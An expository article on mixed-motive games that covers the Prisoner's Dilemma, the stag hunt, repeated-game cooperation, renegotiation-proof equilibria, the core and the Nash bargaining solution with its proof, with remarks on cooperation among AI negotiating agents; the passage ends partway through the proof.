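# Efficient and stable outcomes in mixed-motive games: bargaining solutions, correlated equilibria and AI agents

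## Games in which interests partly conflict

In a mixed-motive game, two or more decision-makers have some interests in common and some in conflict. A buyer and a seller both gain if a house sells for a price between what it is worth to each of them, but every extra pound helps the seller and hurts the buyer. Most dealings between people, firms and governments are like this. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Mixed Motive Settings*, part of a curriculum on cooperation among AI systems, places mixed-motive games between the simpler cases of fully cooperative settings, where whatever is good for one participant is equally good for the rest, and fully competitive (zero-sum) settings, where what is good for one is always bad for the others.

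The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* defines the subject as the study of how interdependent choices produce outcomes, including outcomes that nobody intended. Mixed motives make unintended outcomes likely. The outcome that would suit everyone jointly may not last, because somebody gains by deviating from it. The outcomes that do last may be wasteful, or there may be several of them and the participants may want different ones. Economists have long encountered this problem in wage negotiations and in trade between states, and it also arises for software. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché et al., 2021) considers two companies that separately train systems to negotiate for them and then deploy them without consulting each other. Both companies may want a deal, but negotiations may still fail because the two systems follow different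 ideas of which deals are fair.

### Players, strategies and payoffs

A game consists of a set of players, the strategies open to each, and a numerical payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player is anyone or anything that makes decisions as a unit, such as a person, a firm or a government. A pure strategy is a definite plan of action. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over pure strategies, as when a goalkeeper dives left half the time. In *A course in game theory*, Osborne and Rubinstein (1994) say that a game describes what the players can do and what they want, but not what they do. They call a claim about which outcomes may emerge a "solution".

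Payoffs are utilities, numbers that represent a player's preferences, including preferences between gambles, rather than amounts of money. *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) gives the example of a Mr Smith who might expect a Buick, a Cadillac, or the toss of a coin between them. Suppose Smith likes the Cadillac best and no car least, and we give these utilities of 1 and 0. The utility of the Buick is then the chance of a Cadillac (with no car otherwise) that Smith finds exactly as good as a Buick for certain. If that chance is 70 per cent, the Buick has utility 0.7. When a person's preferences over gambles meet a few consistency conditions, ranking gambles by expected utility matches those preferences. A gamble's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. Utilities can also reflect concern for other people, so if Smith cares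 whether his neighbour gets a car, his utilities already include that.

The 0 and the 1 in this construction were arbitrary. If u is a valid utility function for Smith, then so is au + b for any positive a and any b, because multiplying all his numbers by ten or adding seven to each does not change how he ranks gambles. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, in where zero lies and how large a degree is. So a payoff of 0 does not mean "nothing", and a negative payoff is not necessarily a loss. Nor does a payoff of 3 to each of two players mean that they are equally well off, since each player's scale was fixed separately. Adding utilities across people, or calling a division of them equal, requires a further assumption. One common choice is transferable utility, the assumption that players can pay each other in a currency they all value equally.

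### A game with one equilibrium, and a bad one

The best-known mixed-motive game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. Albert Tucker, Nash's thesis adviser, invented it in 1950 as an example for a seminar at Stanford (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994, *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*). Two players, Row and Column, simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell of the payoff table lists Row's payoff first.

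| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player gains by changing only their own. If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does better by defecting in both cases, and the same is true for Column, so mutual defection is an equilibrium.

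Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in mixed strategies as well as pure ones, because any probability a player puts on cooperation lowers that player's expected payoff, whatever the opponent does. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) takes the case where Row cooperates with probability 0.5 and Column, independently, with probability 0.25. The four cells then have probabilities 0.125, 0.375, 0.125 and 0.375 (reading along the rows), and Row's expected payoff is 0.125 × 3 + 0.375 × 0 + 0.125 × 5 + 0.375 × 1 = 1.375. Against this opponent, Row would get 2 by always defecting and only 0.75 by always cooperating.

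An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no feasible alternative makes someone better off without making anyone else worse off. Mutual cooperation is efficient because every alternative to (3, 3) leaves at least one player worse off. The two lopsided outcomes are also efficient. For example, (5, 0) may look unjust, but every alternative gives Row less. Only (1, 1), the game's one equilibrium, is inefficient, because both players prefer (3, 3). Neither player has made a mistake, and each would defect again in a single game with a stranger, though repeated play between the same two players can change this. Mäler, in his *Award ceremony speech* for the 1994 economics prize, named trade wars and the excessive emission of pollutants as international cases in which individually rational conduct leads to collective irrationality.

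### A game with two good equilibria

In other games, the players' problem is agreeing on an outcome rather than resisting temptation. For example, two friends want to go to a concert together. Row prefers Bach and Column prefers Stravinsky, but both would rather hear either composer together than go alone.

| | Column: Bach | Column: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: Bach** | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **Row: Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

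If both go to Bach, a player who switches alone drops to 0, so neither switches. The same is true if both go to Stravinsky, so there are two equilibria in pure strategies. Both are efficient, since moving from one to the other helps one friend and hurts the other. But the friends have no way to settle on one. If each holds out for their favourite concert, Row goes to Bach and Column to Stravinsky, and both get 0. They also get 0 if each gives way and goes to the other's favourite.

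In a third equilibrium, each friend picks their own favourite with probability 3/5. Column then expects 3/5 × 2 = 6/5 from going to Bach and 2/5 × 3 = 6/5 from going to Stravinsky, so has no reason to change the mix, and Row is in the same position. This equilibrium is poor because the friends miss each other 52 per cent of the time and each expects only 1.2, less than the 2 they would get by going together to the concert they like less. Garrido-Merchán finds the same pattern in a version with smaller payoffs, under the game's older name, the battle of the sexes. Nash (1951) proved in *Non-Cooperative Games* that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed. The theorem does not guarantee that there is only one, or that the players will find the same one.

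The two tables illustrate a social dilemma and a bargaining problem. In a social dilemma, the standard example being the Prisoner's Dilemma, there is one obvious cooperative outcome and each player is tempted to leave it. In a bargaining problem there are several cooperative outcomes, all better for everyone than failing to agree, and the players rank them differently. Nash described the bargaining situation as one where two people can "collaborate for mutual benefit in more than one way", and most of the difficulty comes from there being more than one way. In Bach or Stravinsky, neither action is obviously the cooperative one, because going to Bach supports one good outcome and rules out the other.

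Stastny and colleagues draw this distinction because much of the research on cooperation among learning systems had used games resembling the Prisoner's Dilemma. Success in those games may not carry over, since a system can learn not to defect without learning how to settle a dispute over which cooperative outcome to aim for. For the concert game with the table's payoffs, they point to an obvious remedy, which is for the friends to choose a concert by tossing a fair coin that both can see. Each then has an expected payoff of 2.5, and they never end up in different halls. This remedy depends on the game's symmetry, and in an asymmetric version, reasonable principles of fairness can support different outcomes.

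Real cases often combine a temptation to free-ride with disagreement over terms. For example, each country may be tempted to pollute while the others limit their pollution, and countries that sincerely want a climate agreement still disagree about how to share the burden.

### The feasible set, the frontier and the fallback point

The contrast is easier to see on a graph with Row's payoff on the horizontal axis and Column's on the vertical. Each cell of the table is a point on the graph. The players can also arrange a lottery over the cells. A lottery between two outcomes has expected payoffs on the straight line between their points, so the lotteries together fill in the whole area that the points enclose. This area is the feasible set, which contains every combination of payoffs the players could jointly bring about. It is always convex, meaning that a straight line between any two points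 in the set stays inside it.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, the feasible set is a kite with corners at (1, 1), (0, 5), (3, 3) and (5, 0). Its efficient points form the Pareto frontier, which runs from (0, 5) through (3, 3) to (5, 0). The equilibrium is at (1, 1), the corner opposite (3, 3). For Bach or Stravinsky, the feasible set is a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (3, 2) and (2, 3). The frontier is the edge between the two concerts, (3, 2) and (2, 3), and the coin toss is at its midpoint. The good equilibria are already on the frontier, but the players still have to settle on one point along it.

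A bargaining problem also needs a fallback point, which is the payoffs the players get if they reach no agreement. It is also called the disagreement point or the threat point. *Individual Rationality and Nash's Solution to the Bargaining Problem* (Roth, 1977) states the problem compactly as a convex set of feasible payoff pairs together with one point in it that represents the status quo. This leaves out everything else about the situation, such as who speaks first or how long the talks last. Nash placed the fallback point at (0, 0), which he could do without loss of generality because utility has no natural zero. Even then, the size of each player's unit of utility remains arbitrary.

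That arbitrariness rules out some ways of choosing a point, such as taking the one with the largest total payoff. In the concert game, the payoffs at each of the two equilibria add up to 5. Multiplying Column's payoffs by ten doesn't change what Column wants, the equilibria or the efficient outcomes. But the totals become 23 for Bach and 32 for Stravinsky, so the rule now selects Stravinsky only because of the change in units.

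The fallback point also limits which efficient outcomes the players might agree on. If failure to agree in the Prisoner's Dilemma means mutual defection, neither player will accept less than 1, which leaves the part of the frontier from (1, 4⅓) through (3, 3) to (4⅓, 1). So even in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who can make binding agreements have something to bargain over. Row could propose a coin toss between mutual cooperation and an outcome in which Row alone defects. The expected payoffs would be (4, 1.5), so Column would still do better than at (1, 1). The game is a social dilemma in practice because (3, 3) is so obvious that few people would think of proposing anything else.

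The fallback is less clear in the concert game, because the payoff table does not determine what happens if talks fail. The friends might stubbornly go to different halls and each get 0, or each might randomise and expect 1.2. Choosing between these fallbacks requires a judgement about the situation, and the choice can affect the bargain.

### Agreements with and without an enforcer

The two branches of game theory differ in whether players can make binding agreements. In cooperative theory they can, and Nash imagined an umpire who enforces what they agree. In non-cooperative theory there is no umpire, so an agreement holds only if each player wants to keep it when the time comes. A Nash equilibrium is a self-enforcing agreement of this kind.

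A contract with penalties can get the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma to (3, 3). The same contract hardly helps the concert-goers, because they would keep an agreement to attend either concert together even without penalties, and they still have to agree on which one.

In the Nobel seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded, John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 prize with Nash, described cooperative games as those in which players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats. A cooperative game in this sense need not be friendly, since a blackmailer who can irrevocably commit to publishing the photographs is playing one. Two neighbours who keep a promise only because it suits them both are playing a non-cooperative game. Osborne and Rubinstein think the two names describe the difference badly, and they draw the distinction differently. They call a model non-cooperative if it starts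 from what individual players can do, and cooperative if it starts from what groups can do jointly.

Nash worked on both cooperative and non-cooperative game theory and proposed a way to connect them, which became known as Nash's program. His idea was to model the negotiation itself as a larger game, with offers, refusals and threats as moves, and to use its equilibrium payoffs as the value of the original cooperative problem. Harsanyi attributed part of the shift towards non-cooperative models in about the 1970s to this idea. Some theorists came to regard non-cooperative models as more basic than cooperative ones, a view that Osborne and Rubinstein explicitly reject.

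## Why efficient outcomes can be unstable and stable ones inefficient

Efficient outcomes fail to last for several reasons. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, no efficient outcome is an equilibrium, so self-interest alone cannot keep the players at (3, 3). In other games an efficient equilibrium exists, but a cautious player may avoid it. At some outcomes, no player gains by deviating alone, but two or more players gain by deviating together.

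### An efficient equilibrium that players may miss

In the stag hunt, two hunters choose what to hunt without seeing each other's choice. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone.

| | Column: stag | Column: hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Row: hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If both hunt stag, a hunter who switches to hare drops from 4 to 3. If both hunt hare, a hunter who switches to stag drops from 3 to 0. Both outcomes are equilibria, but only (4, 4) is efficient, since every other cell is worse for both hunters. The hunters have no reason to cheat on a stag hunt or to disagree about which efficient outcome to choose, but they can still get stuck hunting hare because neither gains by switching alone.

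Each hunter may doubt that the other will hunt stag. If Row thinks Column will hunt stag with probability p, Row expects 4p from stag and 3 from hare, so stag is worth hunting only if p is at least 3/4. A hunter who is 70 per cent sure that the other will hunt stag expects 2.8 from stag and does better with hare. Column makes the same calculation about Row, so Row may hunt hare merely because Row suspects that Column has doubts. The game also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each hunts stag with probability 3/4 and expects a payoff of 3.

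Game theorists call the stag equilibrium payoff-dominant, because both players prefer it, and the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. In a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action does better against a partner who is equally likely to choose either. Against such a partner, stag pays 2 on average and hare pays 3. The distinction matters for software that learns by trial and error. Garrido-Merchán notes that agents learning independently and with some noise tend to select the risk-dominant equilibrium rather than the payoff-dominant one.

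Talking beforehand may help. With these payoffs, a hare hunter gets 3 whatever the other does and so has no reason to lie about the plan. If a lone hare hunter instead got 3.5, because nobody else was after the hares, each hunter would want the other to hunt stag whatever they planned to do themselves. A promise to hunt stag would then no longer be good evidence that the hunter making it would keep it.

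### Measuring the loss

Two ratios measure how much total payoff the players lose by settling on an equilibrium, with a ratio of 1 meaning no loss. The price of anarchy is the largest total payoff the players could achieve divided by the total at the worst equilibrium. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead.

| | Largest total | Worst equilibrium | Best equilibrium | Price of anarchy | Price of stability |
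|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| **Stag hunt** | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4/3 | 1 |

Anshelevich, Dasgupta and colleagues studied networks that self-interested users build together in *The Price of Stability for Network Design with Fair Cost Allocation*. They worked with costs rather than payoffs, so their ratio is inverted, with the equilibrium's cost in the numerator. They interpret the best equilibrium as the best plan that someone could propose without any user defecting from it. In the stag hunt, a trusted adviser could recover the entire loss by telling the players to hunt stag. Such advice would not help in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, where the players need a contract, different payoffs or a longer relationship.

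Unlike Pareto efficiency, both ratios need a common unit of payoff and a meaningful zero. Adding 1 to every payoff in the Prisoner's Dilemma changes nobody's preferences, but the price of anarchy falls from 3 to 8/4 = 2. The ratios make most sense for quantities like money or travel time. They also don't measure how the total is divided among the players. In the concert game from the previous section, the price of stability is 1 because both concerts give a total of 5, but the friends disagree about which to attend.

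### How repetition makes cooperation stable

Suppose the same two players play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no known last round, and each sees the other's past moves. The discount factor δ is how much a payoff of 1 in the next round is worth now. It can represent patience or the probability that there will be a next round.

Consider the strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and then defecting for ever, which game theorists call grim trigger. If both players use it, each gets 3 in every round, worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ). A player who defects gets 5 now and 1 in every later round, worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

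3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth 5 and defection about 5.67. At δ = 0.6, cooperation is worth 7.5 and defection 6.5. If δ is the chance of another round, the threshold means the game lasts two rounds on average. Each player is also willing to carry out the threat, because defecting is the best response to someone who will always defect.

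Cooperation requires more patience when the punishment for defecting is milder. Tit-for-tat starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's previous move. Garrido-Merchán calculates that the most tempting plan against it is to alternate between defecting and cooperating, which yields payoffs of 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on. This is worth 5/(1 − δ²), which is more than the 3/(1 − δ) from steady cooperation whenever δ is below 2/3. At δ = 0.6, for example, alternating is worth 7.81 and steady cooperation 7.5. So tit-for-tat sustains cooperation only when δ is at least 2/3. Garrido-Merchán concludes that if two learning systems defect at δ = 0.4 and cooperate at δ = 0.6, the experimenter may have measured the threshold in the game rather than anything about the learning method.

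The argument works only if there is no known last round. If both players know that round 100 is the last, they will defect in it, because nobody can punish them afterwards. Knowing this, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

### The folk theorem and its cost

Repetition also allows equilibria other than steady cooperation. For example, the players could take turns, with Row alone defecting in odd rounds and Column alone in even rounds, and switch to permanent defection if anyone breaks the pattern. The player who is due to be exploited gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, then 0 again, and so on, which is worth 5δ/(1 − δ²). Refusing gives 1 in every round from now on, which is worth 1/(1 − δ). Following the pattern is at least as good when δ ≥ 1/4, so taking turns can be an equilibrium for players too impatient to sustain steady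 cooperation. But the player who defects first does better. At δ = 1/4, that player averages 4 a round and the other averages 1, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily.

The general result is the folk theorem. A player's minimax payoff is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1, because a player can always defect. A combination of payoffs is individually rational if it gives every player more than their minimax payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, proved that in two-player games every feasible, individually rational combination is the average payoff of some equilibrium if the players are patient enough. These equilibria are subgame-perfect, meaning that each player's strategy remains a best response after every possible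 history, even one in which someone has cheated. With three or more players, the result requires a further condition, which ensures that the group can reward one player without rewarding all the others equally.

Proofs of this kind of result use strategies in which the players follow a plan that yields the target payoffs. If someone deviates, the others hold that player to the minimax payoff for long enough to cancel the gain, and then everyone returns to the plan. Punishing can lower the punishers' own payoffs, so to make sure they do it, the strategies also threaten anyone who doesn't and, in larger groups, reward those who do. A simpler version, which Fudenberg and Maskin credit to James Friedman, punishes deviation by returning forever to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. This works for any target that every player prefers to the one-shot equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the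 one-shot equilibrium already gives both players their minimax payoff of 1, so the threat of permanent defection is enough to support everything the folk theorem allows.

When the game is repeated, every point of the kite described in the previous section that gives both players more than 1 is an equilibrium payoff for sufficiently patient players. That includes (3, 3), but also (4.3, 1.01), its mirror image (1.01, 4.3), and inefficient points just above (1, 1). Mutual defection in every round also remains an equilibrium. Repetition with δ ≥ 1/2 lowers the price of stability from 3 to 1 but leaves the price of anarchy at 3.

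Repetition therefore makes efficient equilibria possible, but there are many of them and the players rank them differently, so they face a bargaining problem even though the underlying game is a social dilemma. Garrido-Merchán argues that, because there are so many equilibria, a report that two learning agents "reached an equilibrium" of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma conveys almost nothing. The outcome depends on what the agents can remember as well as on how they learn. Agents with no memory of earlier rounds can sustain only mutual defection, while one bit of memory, recording whether anyone has defected, is enough for grim trigger.

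Studying games that end does not by itself narrow the choice. Fudenberg and Maskin note that people often cooperate in long but finite games. Other economists had explained this by assuming that each player sees a small chance that the opponent is "irrational" and will, for example, retaliate at a loss. Their models had produced far fewer equilibria, but Fudenberg and Maskin showed that the equilibria depend on which irrationality the modeller assumes. By varying it, while keeping its probability as small as they liked, they could recover the entire set of payoffs from the infinite game.

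### Would the players carry out the punishment?

Under grim trigger, both players are supposed to accept 1 per round for ever after a single defection, although both would prefer to go back to 3. Subgame perfection requires only that neither player gain by abandoning the punishment alone, but both would gain by abandoning it together. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, Farrell and Maskin (1989) argue that players who can talk will probably agree to abandon it. The victim might propose overlooking the defection this once, and a player who expects that proposal is no longer deterred from defecting.

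Farrell and Maskin therefore look for equilibria whose punishments the players would not both want to cancel. They call an equilibrium weakly renegotiation-proof if its strategies never lead, after any history, to a future that both players like less than another future the same strategies could produce. Grim trigger fails this test because after a defection both players would rather return to cooperation.

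Cooperation survives under a different punishment. A player who cheats must then cooperate for a time while the other defects, after which both cooperate again. The victim gets 5 in each punishment round instead of the 3 from mutual cooperation, so it has no reason to end the punishment early. The cheater gets 0 in those rounds but accepts this because refusing would only restart the punishment.

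With the payoffs used here and δ = 0.6, one round of punishment is too lenient. The offender's future is then worth 0 + 0.6 × 7.5 = 4.5, so cheating yields 5 + 0.6 × 4.5 = 7.7, more than the 7.5 from cooperating. Two rounds of punishment reduce the offender's future to 0.36 × 7.5 = 2.7, so cheating yields 5 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 6.62, less than cooperating. An offender who refuses to submit to the punishment gets 1 now, but the two rounds start again in the next round. Refusing is therefore worth 1 + 0.6 × 2.7 = 2.62, slightly less than the 2.7 from submitting.

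Farrell claimed in early notes that cooperation in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma could not survive renegotiation. Eric van Damme refuted this in *Renegotiation-proof equilibria in repeated prisoners' dilemma* (1989). He found that renegotiation-proof cooperation is possible for exactly the same discount factors as ordinary subgame-perfect cooperation, as Farrell and Maskin acknowledge in *Renegotiation-Proof Equilibrium* (1989).

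The Prisoner's Dilemma is a favourable case because one of its outcomes hurts the offender and benefits the victim. Other games have less suitable punishments. Farrell and Maskin consider two firms that collude to share a monopoly's profit. For the collusion to survive renegotiation, each firm must get more than a ninth of the profit if they compete by choosing quantities, and almost a third if they compete by choosing prices. When firms compete on price, it is hard to protect the punishing firm's profit because the offender can slightly undercut any price it sets.

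In one of Farrell and Maskin's examples, renegotiation prevents any cooperation. Two players play stone, scissors, paper, where the winner gets 1, the loser gets 0, and both get 0 if they tie. Random play gives each an expected 1/3. They could average about 1/2 by taking turns to win, and patient players could ordinarily sustain this by threatening to return to random play. But under any punishment, the offender can secure at least as much as the player punishing them earns. Farrell and Maskin prove that only the one-shot payoffs are weakly renegotiation-proof.

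Such games are exceptional. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, proved that nearly all finite two-player games have an efficient equilibrium that passes the weak test when the players are patient enough. Günther, Kuzmics and Salomon (2019) found an error in Farrell and Maskin's proof of the general conditions for passing the weak test, and gave a correct proof under slightly stronger conditions. The two-round punishment above does not depend on that proof, because it can be checked directly.

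The weak test also allows a bad equilibrium in which both players defect in every round, whatever happens. Their strategies lead to only one future, so they contain no better one to switch to. Farrell and Maskin's stronger test also compares an equilibrium with others that pass the weak test. Permanent defection fails this test when the players are patient, because both would prefer a cooperative equilibrium that passes the weak test. In some games no equilibrium passes the strong test. In the Prisoner's Dilemma some do, but they include efficient agreements that favour Row and others that favour Column, so the players still have to choose between them.

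### Outcomes that groups can overturn

Renegotiation is a joint move by both players, and Nash equilibrium only rules out gains from moves by one player at a time. With three or more players, smaller groups can also act together. Suppose three players have 1 unit of money to divide, and any two of them can take all of it by agreeing between themselves, while a player alone can take nothing.

Suppose the players start with the division (1/2, 1/2, 0). No player gains by walking out alone, but the third can offer the second 0.6 and keep 0.4, which is better for both of them. The first player, who now has nothing, can then offer the third an equal split. This gives (1/2, 0, 1/2), which is open to the same kind of offer as the original division.

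The core is the set of divisions that no group can overturn in this way. To belong to it, a division must distribute everything the players can earn together, and must give each group at least as much in total as the group could earn on its own. This definition assumes transferable utility and groups that can bind their members. In the three-player game the conditions are

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 1, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 1 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 1,

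where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the players' shares. Adding them gives 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 3, so the shares would have to total at least 3/2. The players have only 1, so the core is empty. Every division of the full unit is efficient, and none is stable. Even a third each, which is what the Shapley value (a rule based on players' average contributions) prescribes, gives way when two players leave and take half each.

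Other games have a core, but the divisions in it can be very unequal. Garrido-Merchán gives the standard example, in which two people each own a left glove, a third owns a right glove, and only a matching pair has value. The core's only division gives the pair's whole value to the owner of the right glove. If either owner of a left glove received anything, the other could offer the right glove's owner a better deal.

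A two-player game can also lack a stable outcome if stability requires that no player or group can gain by deviating. In the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, both players would gain by switching together from mutual defection to mutual cooperation, but either would then gain by defecting alone. If only one player cooperates, that player would gain by defecting.

Contracts are the usual remedy, but they do not guarantee efficiency either. *Negotiated Binding Agreements* (Gavan, 2025) models a negotiation in which each player repeatedly proposes an action for themselves, and the proposals become binding once everybody repeats them. Delay does not reduce the players' payoffs, and they know each other's payoffs. Even so, an inefficient agreement can result if each player believes that the other would not confirm anything better. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, both players might propose to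 defect in every round. If one of them proposed to cooperate instead, the only new agreement that could result would bind that player to cooperate while the other defected, so neither has a reason to try.

Gavan suggests that this explains why trade deals keep tariffs that both sides could do without. His model excludes some outcomes that the folk theorem allows, because its players may not threaten anything they would never agree to. He also considers letting groups of players change their negotiating strategies together, which restores efficiency in some games but leaves no equilibrium in others.

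### Which equilibria learning can reach

The examples so far assume that players understand the whole game. In *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational*, So and Ma (2025) study players who only adjust towards whatever currently gives them a higher payoff. Their result is more encouraging than the examples above might suggest, but it holds only under narrow conditions.

In the model, players repeat a game with finitely many actions and can see one another's mixed strategies. Each player knows their own payoffs but not the others' payoffs or how the others learn. In every round, each player moves their mixed strategy a small step towards a smoothed best response, which gives every action some probability and better actions more. The players do not try to influence what the others learn.

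After a small disturbance, learners of this kind return to a strict equilibrium, such as mutual defection, where any player who switches alone does strictly worse. They do not return to a mixed equilibrium in this way, because a player who is mixing is indifferent between several actions. At best, their strategies circle the equilibrium without drifting further away. So and Ma call an equilibrium uniformly stable if, to a first approximation, strategies do not drift away from it however the players adjust them to improve their own payoffs. They prove that if the same condition holds at all strategies near a mixed equilibrium, then no small joint change of strategy from that equilibrium makes every player better off, counting only the part of each player's payoff that depends on that player's own choice.

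The concert game shows why stability and efficiency are connected. In its mixed equilibrium, each friend's expected payoff is only 1.2. If Row becomes slightly more likely to choose Bach, Bach becomes more attractive to Column, and Column's shift makes it more attractive to Row. This feedback lets both friends gain by moving together, and it also drives them away from the equilibrium. The mixed equilibrium of the stag hunt is unstable for the same reason. So and Ma prove that at least some smoothed learning rules cannot settle down near a mixed equilibrium that is not uniformly stable. Near one that meets their stronger condition, all such rules settle arbitrarily close to it if the steps are small enough, though getting closer takes longer.

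The proviso about payoffs limits the theorem considerably. Suppose that in matching pennies, where Row wins 1 from Column if their coins match and loses 1 otherwise, each player also gets a bonus of 4 whenever the other shows heads. Neither can affect their own bonus, so both still choose heads or tails with equal probability, and each expects 2. This equilibrium satisfies So and Ma's condition, but if both always showed heads, Row would get 5 and Column 3. The theorem does not account for the bonuses, which are the only reason the equilibrium is inefficient. It also leaves out harm that players do to each other without affecting their own incentives, as with much pollution.

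The theorem also does not rule out inefficient strict equilibria. Learners can settle into mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, or into hunting hare when both start out less than 3/4 likely to hunt stag. So and Ma leave open whether learners who move away from an inefficient mixed equilibrium can all become better off, even briefly.

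## The Nash bargaining solution

Contracts and repeated play can make efficient outcomes stable, but they usually leave many such outcomes to choose from. In 1950 Nash proposed a rule for choosing one. Economists at the time tended to think that the terms of a bargain depended on the two sides' "bargaining ability", which nobody had modelled. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein recall in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), even John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who had founded game theory a few years earlier, attributed the outcome to the players' psychology.

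Nash took ability out of the problem by assuming that both sides have the same amount of it. His bargainers are also highly rational, and each knows the other's preferences in full. He then asked how much the opportunity to bargain should be worth to each of them, given only the feasible set and the fallback point. His answer, the Nash bargaining solution, is the feasible point that maximises the product of the players' gains,

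(u₁ − f₁)(u₂ − f₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the payoffs from an agreement and f₁ and f₂ are the fallback payoffs. Only agreements that give both players at least their fallback payoffs count.

### Dividing 100

Suppose Row and Column can divide 100 units of money if they agree. If they don't, Row gets 20 and Column gets 40. Each player's utility is the money they receive. If Row's share is x, Row gains x − 20 and Column gains 60 − x. An equal split gives gains of 30 and 10, with a product of 300. Giving 30 to Row and 70 to Column reverses the gains and leaves the product at 300. The largest product, 400, comes from giving 40 to Row and 60 to Column, so that each gains 20. The surplus from agreement is 100 − 20 − 40 = 40, and in problems like this one the rule splits the surplus equally.

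Row's share is 50 + (f₁ − f₂)/2. If Row's fallback improves from 20 to 30, the split moves to 45 and 55. Row gains half of the improvement at Column's expense, even though Row never uses the fallback. If both fallbacks rise by 10, the split stays at 40 and 60.

When utility is not linear in money, the monetary gains are usually unequal. Suppose both fallbacks are 0, Column's utility is still linear, and Row's utility is the square root of the money Row gets. Row is then risk-averse, and would accept a certain 25 in place of an even chance of 100 or nothing. If Row gets x, the product of their utilities is √x × (100 − x), which is largest at x = 33⅓, so Row gets only a third of the money.

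Nash illustrates the solution with a barter between Bill and Jack. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. Nash lists the utility of each item to each of them. At the solution, Bill hands over everything except the box, and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, in units that cannot be compared. The bargain would change if the numbers were amounts of money and the two could also pay each other. They would then choose a swap with the largest total gain, 18, in which Bill also keeps the ball. Bill would pay Jack enough to leave each of them 9 better off.

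### The axioms

Nash argued for the product indirectly, by listing properties that a solution should have and proving that no other rule has them all. Nalebuff sets out these properties as four axioms in *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*.

The solution must be efficient, because two rational players who understand their situation would not settle for an outcome that both could improve on. The other three axioms alone would allow a rule that always chose the fallback point.

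The solution must also be symmetric, meaning that both players get the same payoff if swapping their payoffs leaves the feasible set and the fallback point unchanged. Nash had already assumed that the players bargain equally well, so there is no reason to favour either of them in such a problem.

Independence of the units of utility means that a change in one player's utility scale must not change the agreement. Nash did not number this condition as an axiom because he built it into his setup of the problem. It rules out some arguments that people make when they bargain. Nalebuff describes a negotiation between his company and a partner 2,000 times its size over how to split a saving of $5 million. The partner asked for $4 million, arguing that money mattered less to it, so it needed more to be equally pleased. Nalebuff's side replied that a partner who cared so little about money could easily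 give up $4 million. Both arguments compare one side's utility with the other's, which the condition does not allow. With linear utilities, Nash's rule gives each side $2.5 million.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives requires that if the players would choose an agreement from a large set of options, they still choose it when some of the other options are removed. Nash argued that players who consider an agreement fair when the whole set is open to them should be willing to promise each other not to pursue certain other options. The promise leaves them with a smaller set but gives them no reason to change their minds about what is fair.

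### The proof

The product rule satisfies all four axioms. An outcome that both players could improve on does not have the largest product. In a symmetric convex set, the largest product occurs where the gains are equal. Multiplying one player's utilities by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the same agreement still has the largest product. An agreement with the largest product in a set also has the largest product in any subset that contains that agreement.

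To show that no other rule satisfies his axioms, Nash put the fallback point at (0, 0) and considered the feasible point N with the largest product of the two players' utilities. This point is unique. If two points tied for the largest product, the point halfway between them would also be feasible, because the set is convex, and would have a larger product.

We next rescale both players' utilities so that N becomes (1, 1). By the axiom about units, the solution is rescaled in the same way, so we only need to show that (1, 1) is the solution to the rescaled problem.

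Every feasible point now satisfies u₁ + u₂ ≤ 2. To see why, suppose that some feasible point (a, b) had a + b > 2. By convexity, every point on the line from (1, 1) to (a, b) would be feasible too. Moving a small fraction t of the way along it gives the product

(1 + t(a − 1))(1 + t(b − 1)) = 1 + t(a + b − 2) + t²(a − 1)(b − 1).

When t is small enough, the last term is negligible and the product exceeds 1. But the largest product is 1, so no such point exists.

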